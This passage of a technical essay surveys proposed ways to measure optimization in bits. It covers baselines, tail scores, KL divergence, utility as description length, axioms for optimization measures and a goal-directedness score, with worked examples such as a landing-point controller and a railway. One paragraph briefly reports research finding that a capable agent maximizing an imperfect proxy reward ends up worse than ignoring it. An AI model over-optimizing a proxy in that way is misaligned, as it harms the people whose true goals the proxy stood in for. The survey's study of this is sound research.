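Tail scores add if every step uses the same original baseline. In *Draft introduction to optimization*, Altair defines the "relative optimization" between two states as the difference between their tail scores. Moving from the edge of the best half of outcomes to the edge of the best eighth is 2 bits, and moving from there to the edge of the best thirty-second is 2 more. He points out that the probabilities for two moments might come from different distributions, and then these identities no longer hold.

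### Whether finding the baseline is most of the work

A commenter on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* called finding the right default basically the entire problem. The objection is that the measure is circular, because anyone who can supply the default already knows most of what the measure was supposed to reveal.

This objection isn't serious for the machine in the factory, because the engineer can switch the controller off, drop a few hundred components and measure where they land. A reply in the same discussion likewise proposes setting up the messy room twice, once with the room-tidying robot and once without, and recording what happens. This doesn't require a theory of how difficult tidying is. The objection has more force when no such experiment is possible, such as when the agent is a government or the founder of a company.

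The same commenter imagined two adjacent buttons, one that produces the best possible world and one that produces a taco. Both take the same effort to press, but pressing the first scores enormously high on Yudkowsky's measure. The baseline covers all possible worlds, so the person pressing the button gets credit for the work of whoever installed it. If the baseline is instead a person who presses one of the two buttons at random, choosing the best world scores 1 bit and choosing the taco scores 0.

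A second commenter objected that it would be strange if learning how an agent works made its results less optimized, or if someone who writes an optimization algorithm, and so knows where it will end up, could no longer call it one. *Probability Infects Concepts it Touches* gives similar cases. Astronomers can predict an asteroid's collision years ahead, and a powerful enough predictor could have foreseen the success of Tesla and SpaceX, so it is unclear in what sense either outcome was improbable.

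Altair replied that the observer should work out how surprising the result would be if there were no optimizer, even if the observer believes there is one. Taking the optimizer into account makes the result unsurprising, but it doesn't make the optimizer any weaker.

An observer who is 99 per cent sure that the tidying robot will tidy the room is surprised by only 0.01 bits when it does. The robot still scores 11 bits, however well the observer understands it, because the score is measured against the 1 in 2,048 chance of a tidy room without the robot. Learning more about the room can raise the score. If the chance of a tidy room without the robot turns out to be one in a million, the robot scores 19.9 bits.

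Altair compared the score to length, which measures how much of an object there is without defining what an object is. The commenter who had imagined the two buttons replied that length seems to be a property of the object, while the score seems to be a property of the observer's picture of the world. This worry is mild for a machine with an off switch, because different observers can run the same experiment and agree on the baseline, but it remains for Tesla and SpaceX.

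### Locating the agent in order to forget it

Altair's defence requires an observer to imagine the world without the optimizer. Demski argues in *Meaning and Agency* (2023) that this is harder than it sounds. He uses Yudkowsky's example of a friend who drives a visitor to the airport. The visitor can't predict any of the turns but is confident of arriving.

Suppose the route has ten junctions with three exits each, and only one sequence of turns reaches the airport in time. A driver who turned at random would succeed once in 59,049 tries, so the friend scores 15.8 bits. But the visitor expects the friend to get to the airport, even without knowing which turns the friend will take. To construct the random driver, the visitor has to forget the friend's competence and leave the roads, the car and the traffic as they are. Demski suspects that a general procedure for doing this would need an "agency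 detector" to identify the agent, so that the observer knows what to forget. If so, the measure can only be used to check agents that the observer already suspects.

A reader replied that people judge a friend's competence all the time by imagining a typical person in the friend's place. If a typical driver would catch the flight nine times in ten, the friend's success counts as only 0.15 bits. Demski agreed that people often get meaningful results this way, but he doubted that a satisfying mathematical version exists without some way of detecting agents.

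Altair's *Draft: The optimization toolbox* contains a partial answer. His test case is Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by fixed rules. Some patterns on the grid keep producing gliders, small shapes that travel across it. To locate the source, he would flip cells, rerun the grid and see which changes keep the pattern from producing gliders. The optimizer is "in" the cells that can't be changed without stopping the gliders.

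He notes that flipping an empty cell might create a new shape that crashes into the source, even though the cell was never part of it. He also notes that some optimizers, such as evolution, have no particular location, since life would grow back over almost any square mile of the Earth that someone cleared. Even when the method works, the observer still has to choose a baseline by deciding whether to replace the source with empty cells, random cells or something else.

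Demski's own proposal is based on endorsement. An observer *endorses* an agent, for a given goal, if the observer would copy the agent's choice after learning what it was. For example, if the goal is to guess how a coin landed, a person who hasn't seen the coin endorses someone who has. The baseline is what the observer actually believes before learning the choice, so the observer doesn't have to forget anyone.

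The drawback is that endorsement gives a yes or no instead of a number of bits. Demski hoped to rank agents by whose choice the observer would still follow after hearing another's, and he expected the ranking to be consistent. A reader found a counterexample. One adviser reports a coin correctly three times in four, a second reports it correctly 99 times in 100, and a third reveals only whether the second has just made a mistake. An observer who hears the first and third follows the first, and one who hears the first and second follows the second. But an observer who hears the second and third sometimes overrules the second, because the third has revealed a mistake. The advisers therefore can't be ranked consistently, so they can't be placed on a numerical scale either.

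Endorsement also depends on the observer. Another reader asked whether a strong chess player would then fail to recognise a weaker one as an agent. In a reply about children, Demski suggested judging from the viewpoint of observers with less time, memory or data. That requires choosing how limited those observers should be, which is again a choice of baseline.

### What to report with a number of bits

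No single baseline suits every purpose, so a figure in bits is meaningful only with a description of how it was obtained. Five details matter most.

- **Outcome space.** State what counts as an outcome. If an inspector records only whether a component lands within 2 millimetres of the target, the landing-point controller's KL divergence falls from 2.65 to 2.12 bits. His entropy reduction falls from 4 bits to −0.05, because a machine that usually succeeds is about as unpredictable, on a pass-or-fail scale, as one that usually fails.
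- **Resolution.** State how finely the instrument divides the outcomes. A perfect controller that always hits the target scores 12 bits against the 64-by-64 field if the inspector measures to the nearest millimetre, and 18.6 bits if she measures to the nearest tenth.
- **Baseline.** Name what is absent, what takes its place and what stays the same. Say whether the baseline comes from an experiment, a model or someone's judgement, and whether the systems in a comparison share it.
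- **Horizon.** Say when the measurement takes place and how long the baseline process has been running by then. With the wandering machine, the score is 0.28 bits after one board and 2.65 after 15. *Some Problems with Ordinal Optimization Frame* treats the horizon as a free parameter with no obvious natural value. An agent that accepts losses now for larger gains later will look bad at a short horizon. For a rate, give bits per unit of time.
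- **Direction of the divergence.** Say which distribution supplies the average. The controller's KL divergence from the untouched machine, D(p‖q), is 2.65 bits, but the divergence in the other direction, D(q‖p), is 17.6 bits. For a filter, D(q‖p) is infinite, because the filter rules out outcomes that the baseline allows.

A full entry for the landing-point controller might read, "2.65 bits of KL divergence, D(p‖q), for landing position on two axes, treated as continuous, one drop after correction, relative to the same machine with the controller switched off."

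## Whether the measured bits count as progress towards a goal

The model entry for the landing-point controller gives a baseline, a horizon and a direction of divergence, but no target. If a technician entered the wrong coordinates, the controller would hold components as tightly as before, but around a point 8 millimetres to the right of where they belong.

| Measure | Right point | 8 mm to the right |
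|---|---|---|
| Entropy reduction (bits) | 4.00 | 4.00 |
| KL divergence from the untouched machine (bits) | 2.65 | 5.53 |
| Average tail score (bits) | 4.88 | 0.23 |
| Mean squared distance from the target (mm²) | 2 | 66 |

The untouched machine has a mean squared distance of 32 square millimetres, so the misdirected controller makes the boards worse. Its entropy reduction stays the same because a fixed shift doesn't change entropy. Its KL divergence more than doubles because the untouched machine's landing points are sparser where the misdirected controller aims than at the centre. Both quantities measure change, which counts as progress only once someone supplies a goal. Only the tail score drops, because it uses an order of preference.

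Statisticians meet the same problem when they train a model by minimizing the entropy of its errors. Two models whose predictions differ by a constant have the same error entropy, so training can end with every prediction off by the same amount (*Revisiting the Robustness of the Minimum Error Entropy Criterion*, 2023). Statisticians correct this by estimating the average error after training and adding it to each prediction. Touchette and Lloyd treat entropy as one of several possible criteria. An engineer might instead minimize the distance to a target point or the KL divergence from a target distribution.

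Specifying a goal also takes bits. Picking out one square millimetre of the 64-by-64 field takes 12 bits, and the technician got some of those wrong without affecting the controller's sensing. For an agent that maximizes a proxy reward, an imperfect stand-in for the true one, *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) distinguishes the mutual information between the proxy and the true reward from optimization pressure, a parameter for how hard the agent pursues the proxy. Unless the mutual information is astronomically large, a sufficiently capable agent does worse by maximizing the proxy than by following a policy that ignores it. But if the pressure is low enough, some proxy improves on existing performance, however few bits describe the true reward.

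### Utility as a description length

In *Utility Maximization = Description Length Minimization* (2021), John Wentworth proposed a way to make the number of bits depend on the goal. A code assigns a string of bits to each outcome. The code with the shortest average length for a distribution m uses −log₂ m(x) bits for outcome x, so likely outcomes get short strings. Wentworth chooses m to describe the world someone wants rather than the world as it is. If m gives a finished house a higher probability than a pile of lumber, then turning the lumber into a house shortens the description of the world under this code.

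Any utility function u over finitely many outcomes can be turned into such a distribution by setting

m(x) = 2^u(x) / Z,

where Z is the sum of 2^u(x) over all outcomes. The description length of x is then log₂ Z − u(x). Since Z is fixed, minimizing the average length is the same as maximizing expected utility.

In the railway example, if a punctual train has a utility of 1 and a late one 0, then m gives punctuality a probability of 2/3. Describing a punctual train takes 0.585 bits, and describing a late one takes 1.585. When the managers raise punctuality from 10 to 90 per cent, the average description length falls from 1.485 to 0.685 bits, a reduction of 0.8 bits that equals the rise in expected utility.

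The average length is a cross-entropy, so it splits into H(p) + D(p‖m). The first term is smaller when the world is more predictable, and the second is smaller when it more closely resembles the desired world. On the railway the entropy is the same before and after, so the whole saving comes from the second term. A reader of *Utility Maximization = Description Length Minimization* connected this to an old puzzle: if people act only to make the world match their predictions, as some theories hold, why don't they sit in a dark room, where nothing surprising happens? In Wentworth's version, a dark room has a short description only if m already gives dark rooms high probability. The misdirected controller similarly produces a world with low entropy but a large divergence from m.

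*Towards Measures of Optimisation* accepts the equivalence but denies that it gives a useful measure in bits. A utility function represents preferences between gambles, and multiplying every utility by ten changes the description lengths but not those preferences. If a punctual train has a utility of 10, the managers' improvement saves 8 bits instead of 0.8. Wentworth had already noted that his construction gives a family of distributions, one for each scale.

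A commenter suggested that the scale might be real, because actual systems probably don't always pick the best option, and how sharply they favour better ones would determine the scale. A co-author of the post agreed that this was possible, but asked how anyone would find the scale.

MacDermott and his co-author had tried to remove the scale by measuring utilities from the worst outcome. They take the baseline's expected utility above that floor, find the share that comes from outcomes at least as good as the one achieved, and define the score as minus the log of that share. With three equally likely outcomes worth 0, 1 and 2, reaching the best scores 0.58 bits. Adding an outcome worth −1,000 that never happens raises the score to 1.58 bits. According to the post, such additions push the score arbitrarily low, but under the published formula they push it towards the ordinary tail score, here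 log₂ 3. Either way, a measure that depends on an impossible outcome is hard to defend.

### Six conditions and what satisfies them

In a sequel, *Optimisation Measures* (2023), the same two authors wrote down what they wanted from a measure that uses a baseline, an achieved distribution and a utility function:

1. Small changes in the probabilities or utilities change the score only slightly.
2. Multiplying all utilities by the same positive number leaves the score unchanged.
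3. Adding the same number to all utilities leaves it unchanged.
4. The score is zero if expected utility is the same as under the baseline.
5. Higher expected utility always means a higher score.
6. If an agent tosses a coin to choose between two ways of acting, its score is the average of their two scores, and likewise for uneven odds.

They also had an informal seventh condition, that the measure should be "interesting and not weird". In particular, it shouldn't just be expected utility under another name.

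The first six conditions together force exactly that. The sixth means that the score of a distribution is the average of scores f(x) for individual outcomes, much as entropy is the average information in an outcome. So f works like a utility function. By the fifth condition, f ranks every pair of distributions the same way as u does. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, the standard result on preferences between gambles, then implies that f is u multiplied by a positive number k, plus a constant. The fourth condition fixes the constant, because the baseline must average zero. What remains is

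score = k × (E_p[u] − E_q[u]).

The factor k can depend on the baseline and the utility function, and conditions 2 and 3 require it to halve when all the utilities double. One commenter suggested dividing the improvement by the standard deviation of utility under the baseline. This meets the requirement whenever utility varies under the baseline, but it measures improvement in standard deviations instead of bits. The railway's improvement is then 0.8/0.3 = 2.67 standard deviations. Making every train punctual scores 3 and making every train late scores −0.33, although entropy reduction gave those two results the same score.

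An older proposal by Altair amounts to dividing the rise in expected utility by the expected utility under the baseline. This violates the third condition. Raising punctuality from 10 to 90 per cent scores 8 if late and punctual trains are worth 0 and 1, but only 0.08 if they are worth 10 and 11.

The result falls short of an impossibility theorem, since nobody has defined "interesting" and some choice of k might still be informative. *Optimisation Measures* calls it moderately strong evidence against finding such a measure. The post also raises the possibility that the analogy with Shannon put form over substance, and that a search of this kind should start from a definite use. This seems the more serious worry, because someone who needs the number for a specific purpose, such as choosing between a sensor and a larger batch of candidates, can give up some of the six conditions.

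The tail score meets only the second, third and sixth conditions. To show how it breaks the fifth, *Optimisation Measures* uses three outcomes that are equally likely under the baseline:

| Outcome | Utility | Tail score (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Worst | 0 | 0 |
| Middle | 3 | 0.585 |
| Best | 4 | 1.585 |

A process that always reaches the middle outcome has an expected utility of 3 and a tail score of 0.585 bits. One that reaches the best and worst outcomes half the time each has an expected utility of 2 and an average tail score of 0.792 bits. The two measures rank the processes in opposite orders because they space the outcomes differently. The middle outcome is three quarters of the way from worst to best by utility, but little more than a third of the way by tail score. The average tail score is a kind of expected utility in which the baseline's probabilities set the distances between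 outcomes.

### Counting only the divergence that was needed

*Optimisation Measures* presents a proposal by Scott Garrabrant that gives up the sixth condition. The proposal starts from a measure of how much an action disturbs the world, regardless of any goal. The action's credit is the smallest disturbance that would have achieved at least as high an expected utility, and any disturbance beyond that is wasted.

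Suppose four outcomes are equally likely under the baseline, two good and two bad, and a process always reaches the same good outcome. Its KL divergence, D(p‖q), is log₂ 4 = 2 bits. A process that split its results evenly between the two good outcomes would succeed just as often with a divergence of 1 bit. So only 1 of the 2 bits was needed to reach a good outcome, and the other came from choosing between two equally good ones.

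Garrabrant's measure is similar to separating reward-relevant KL from the rest, as with trained policies, but it also removes any KL beyond the minimum needed to reach the policy's expected reward. The landing-point controller has no such excess, because with utility equal to minus the squared distance, no distribution achieves a mean squared distance of 2 square millimetres with a D(p‖q) below 2.65 bits.

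Garrabrant's formula, however, uses the divergence in the other direction, D(q‖p). The controller's D(q‖p) is 17.6 bits, but 3.17 bits would be enough to get the same mean squared distance. A distribution could do this by leaving about a sixteenth of the baseline's distant landings in place and putting nearly everything else almost exactly on the target. The controller's D(q‖p) is much larger because it makes distant landings so rare, which does little to reduce the mean squared distance.

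When expected utility falls, the score is negative, and its size is the smallest divergence that would make the world as good as the baseline again. The misdirected controller scores −1.00 bits, so at least the sign is correct. *Optimisation Measures* treats this score as a measure of accidental damage. For deliberate harm, it suggests using the smallest divergence from the baseline that would do at least as badly.

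Without the sixth condition, individual outcomes have no score of their own. *Optimisation Measures* compares this to having entropy without information. An observer can score a single run with the tail score but not with a measure that lacks this condition, so they have to know or estimate the whole distribution.

### What the direction changes for selectors and controllers

Return to the four outcomes, and suppose a process succeeds with some probability and wastes nothing. The two directions then give these scores:

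| Success rate | D(p‖q) (bits) | D(q‖p) (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% (the baseline) | 0 | 0 |
| 75% | 0.19 | 0.21 |
| 90% | 0.53 | 0.74 |
| 99% | 0.92 | 2.33 |
| 99.9% | 0.99 | 3.98 |
| 100% | 1 | infinite |

D(p‖q) can't exceed 1 bit, as in best-of-n with two equally likely outcomes. D(q‖p) keeps growing as failures become rarer and is infinite once they stop, as it is for a filter.

If each draw succeeds half the time, a selector that recognises success and picks the best of 16 draws fails once in 65,536 tries. A controller with a slightly unreliable mechanism might fail once in a thousand. Their scores by D(p‖q) are almost equal, at 0.9997 bits for the selector and 0.989 for the controller. By D(q‖p), the selector scores 7.0 bits and the controller 4.0, and each further draw adds about half a bit to the selector's score. A controller that never failed would have an infinite score by D(q‖p),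 higher than that of any selector with a fixed number of draws.

Garrabrant's direction, D(q‖p), therefore mainly measures reliability, which may be what a buyer wants if one failure is ruinous. It is awkward as a common scale, though, because a simple device that can't fail gets the same infinite score as a sophisticated one. The score also isn't limited by how much information a controller observes. Suppose a controller observes 1 bit and always succeeds, where shuffled actions would succeed half the time. Its D(p‖q) is exactly 1 bit, which the shuffled-action bound allows, but its D(q‖p) is infinite. For comparing selectors with controllers, it seems better to apply Garrabrant's idea to D(p‖q) and report the failure rate separately.

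### Orderings instead of utilities

Altair does not think a measure of optimization should involve utilities. *Draft introduction to optimization* defines optimization as the movement of a system's state up an ordering, which is "emphatically not a utility function". For example, a probe that rolls to the bottom of a crater keeps getting lower, and we can describe this without a number for how much better one height is than another.

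Altair expands on this in the comments on *Towards Measures of Optimisation*. Suppose five states run from A, the worst, to E, the best. An agent choosing between a gamble on B or D and a gamble on A or E needs to know how much better E is than D. Gradient descent only follows a slope downwards, and natural selection produces mutations, some of which die out. In his view, neither has to weigh gambles, so utilities belong to the theory of agents, a special class of optimizers. Other commenters doubted this distinction, and one pointed out that gradient descent can be described as minimizing a utility locally.

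*Some Problems with Ordinal Optimization Frame* argues that an ordering alone can't rank two processes with uncertain results, and that converting the ordering into tail scores and maximizing their average is just another way of maximizing a reward. *Order-theoretic optimization*, a page by the group Dovetail that defends the ordering view, concedes part of this. It says that an ordering shows whether a system is going up, but that comparing how strongly two systems optimize typically also takes a probability measure or a utility function.

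Sometimes the ordering of outcomes is enough to compare two processes. If, for every level of quality, one process is at least as likely as the other to reach it, that process has at least as high an expected utility under any utility function that respects the ordering, and at least as high an average tail score. Best-of-16 meets this condition relative to best-of-4, provided the score measures quality correctly. The dispute matters when one process does better at the top and worse at the bottom, as in the three-outcome example. The tail score then ranks the two processes by spacing outcomes according to their rarity under the baseline, and there is no reason to expect that spacing to match how much anyone values the outcomes.

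### Difficult outcomes and desirable ones

The fourth and fifth conditions tie the score to desirability, and a commenter objected that this is the wrong thing to measure. Someone who wants money could take a menial job or get away with an armed robbery. If the job pays more, these conditions give it the higher score, although the robbery is surely harder to pull off.

Suppose that under the baseline the person gets the job half the time, gets away with a robbery once in a thousand times, and otherwise earns nothing. Always getting the job has a KL divergence of 1 bit, and always getting away with the robbery has one of 9.97 bits, because KL divergence here depends on how unlikely the outcome was under the baseline, regardless of how good it is. The robbery's tail score is slightly less than 1 bit, because that score uses the probability of doing at least as well, which includes getting the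 better-paid job.

One author found the objection reasonable but defended the other intuition, that perhaps only useful optimization deserves credit. In that sense, a robbery that brings in little money isn't impressive. He added that a desirable result can be a sign that someone had many options, whereas a difficult result needn't be, since people don't usually aim for difficulty.

The choice also affects comparisons between systems with different goals. Another commenter imagined two identical agents, one with an easy task and one with an impossible task. A measure of ability should rate them equally, while a measure of results should favour the one that succeeds. The reply was that the agent with the easy task probably has more optimization power, even if the comparison is unfair. The same difficulty arises when comparing a selector and a controller that pursue different goals, even if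 both scores are in bits.

### Scores over a sequence of steps

*Optimisation Measures* considers only a single change from baseline to result, and names sequences of changes as the most interesting direction for later work. One natural requirement is that the total score for two successive changes should equal the sum of their separate scores. Entropy reductions and differences in tail score meet this requirement as long as the reference distribution stays fixed.

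Even if bits can be added, it is still unclear whether to score the whole path or only the final state. Suppose an investor's tail scores over three years are 1, 0 and 5 bits, while a rival's are 2, 3 and 3. The investor finishes 2 bits ahead, but the rival has the higher total, 8 bits to 6. Altair says he never adds up scores along a path, because only the goodness of the later state matters to him. In *Draft: The optimization toolbox* he divides the gain between two states by the time it took and calls the result optimization power. *Some Problems with Ordinal Optimization Frame* tries the sum, with or without discounting later steps. Scoring only the final state suits selection, where the discarded candidates don't matter. The sum makes more sense for a thermostat, because its owner lives through every hour.

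*Information based approach to stochastic control problems* (2019) notes that the many-step version of Touchette and Lloyd's theorem on the limits of control is very weak. It guarantees only that some strategy obeys the bound obtained by adding up the information at each step. Other strategies may violate this bound because the sum leaves out correlations between earlier measurements and the current action.

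*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) presents the most developed later measure. It measures how much better an observer can predict a system's decisions by assuming that the system pursues a given utility function than by assuming that it acts at random. The observer's model assigns each action a probability that rises exponentially with its expected utility, and a parameter β sets how steeply. The score is the average improvement in log probability, summed over all the decisions, at whichever β predicts best.

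In one example, a mouse sees cheese on its left or right and walks towards it 80 per cent of the time. The best model also gives an 80 per cent probability of the mouse walking towards the cheese, and the score is 0.19 nats, or 0.28 bits. A mouse that always finds the cheese scores 1 bit. Multiplying the utilities by ten doesn't change the score, because the best β becomes a tenth as large. The observer can therefore get the scale by fitting it to the behaviour.

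For a single decision, the score is also Garrabrant's idea in the D(p‖q) direction, with random action as the baseline. The score is the divergence from random action of the best-fitting model, which is the most random policy with the same expected utility as the system. An agent that has four actions, two of them good, and always takes the same good one diverges from random action by 2 bits. It scores only 1 bit because the best-fitting model splits its predictions equally between the two good actions.

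The score has no sign, so a mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 1 bit. Similarly, a controller that reliably maximized the error would score as high as one that minimized it. MacDermott and colleagues mention a simple fix, which is to make the score negative whenever the system does worse than random action.

One test of the measure used a small grid world where an agent has to reach a goal without falling off a cliff. The score fell towards zero as the agent's moves became more random. It also fell when the agent remained optimal but the goal grew from one square to as many as four along each edge, because doing well on an easier task is weaker evidence that the agent is pursuing it. So the agent with the easier task scores lower here, the opposite of the answer in the earlier discussion.

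The measure's baseline is defined over actions rather than outcomes, which is a drawback in a common scale for selection and control. A selector who picks the one best board out of 16 in a single decision scores 4 bits, the information in her index, rather than the 2.65 bits by which she changes the output. A controller that makes ten corrections, each with 16 possible settings and one best choice, scores 40 bits, and each further correction adds 4. Calculating the score also requires running other policies in the same environment, so a record of past behaviour isn't enough. Two almost identical policies can get very different scores if their first moves differ and lead them to spend their time in different places.
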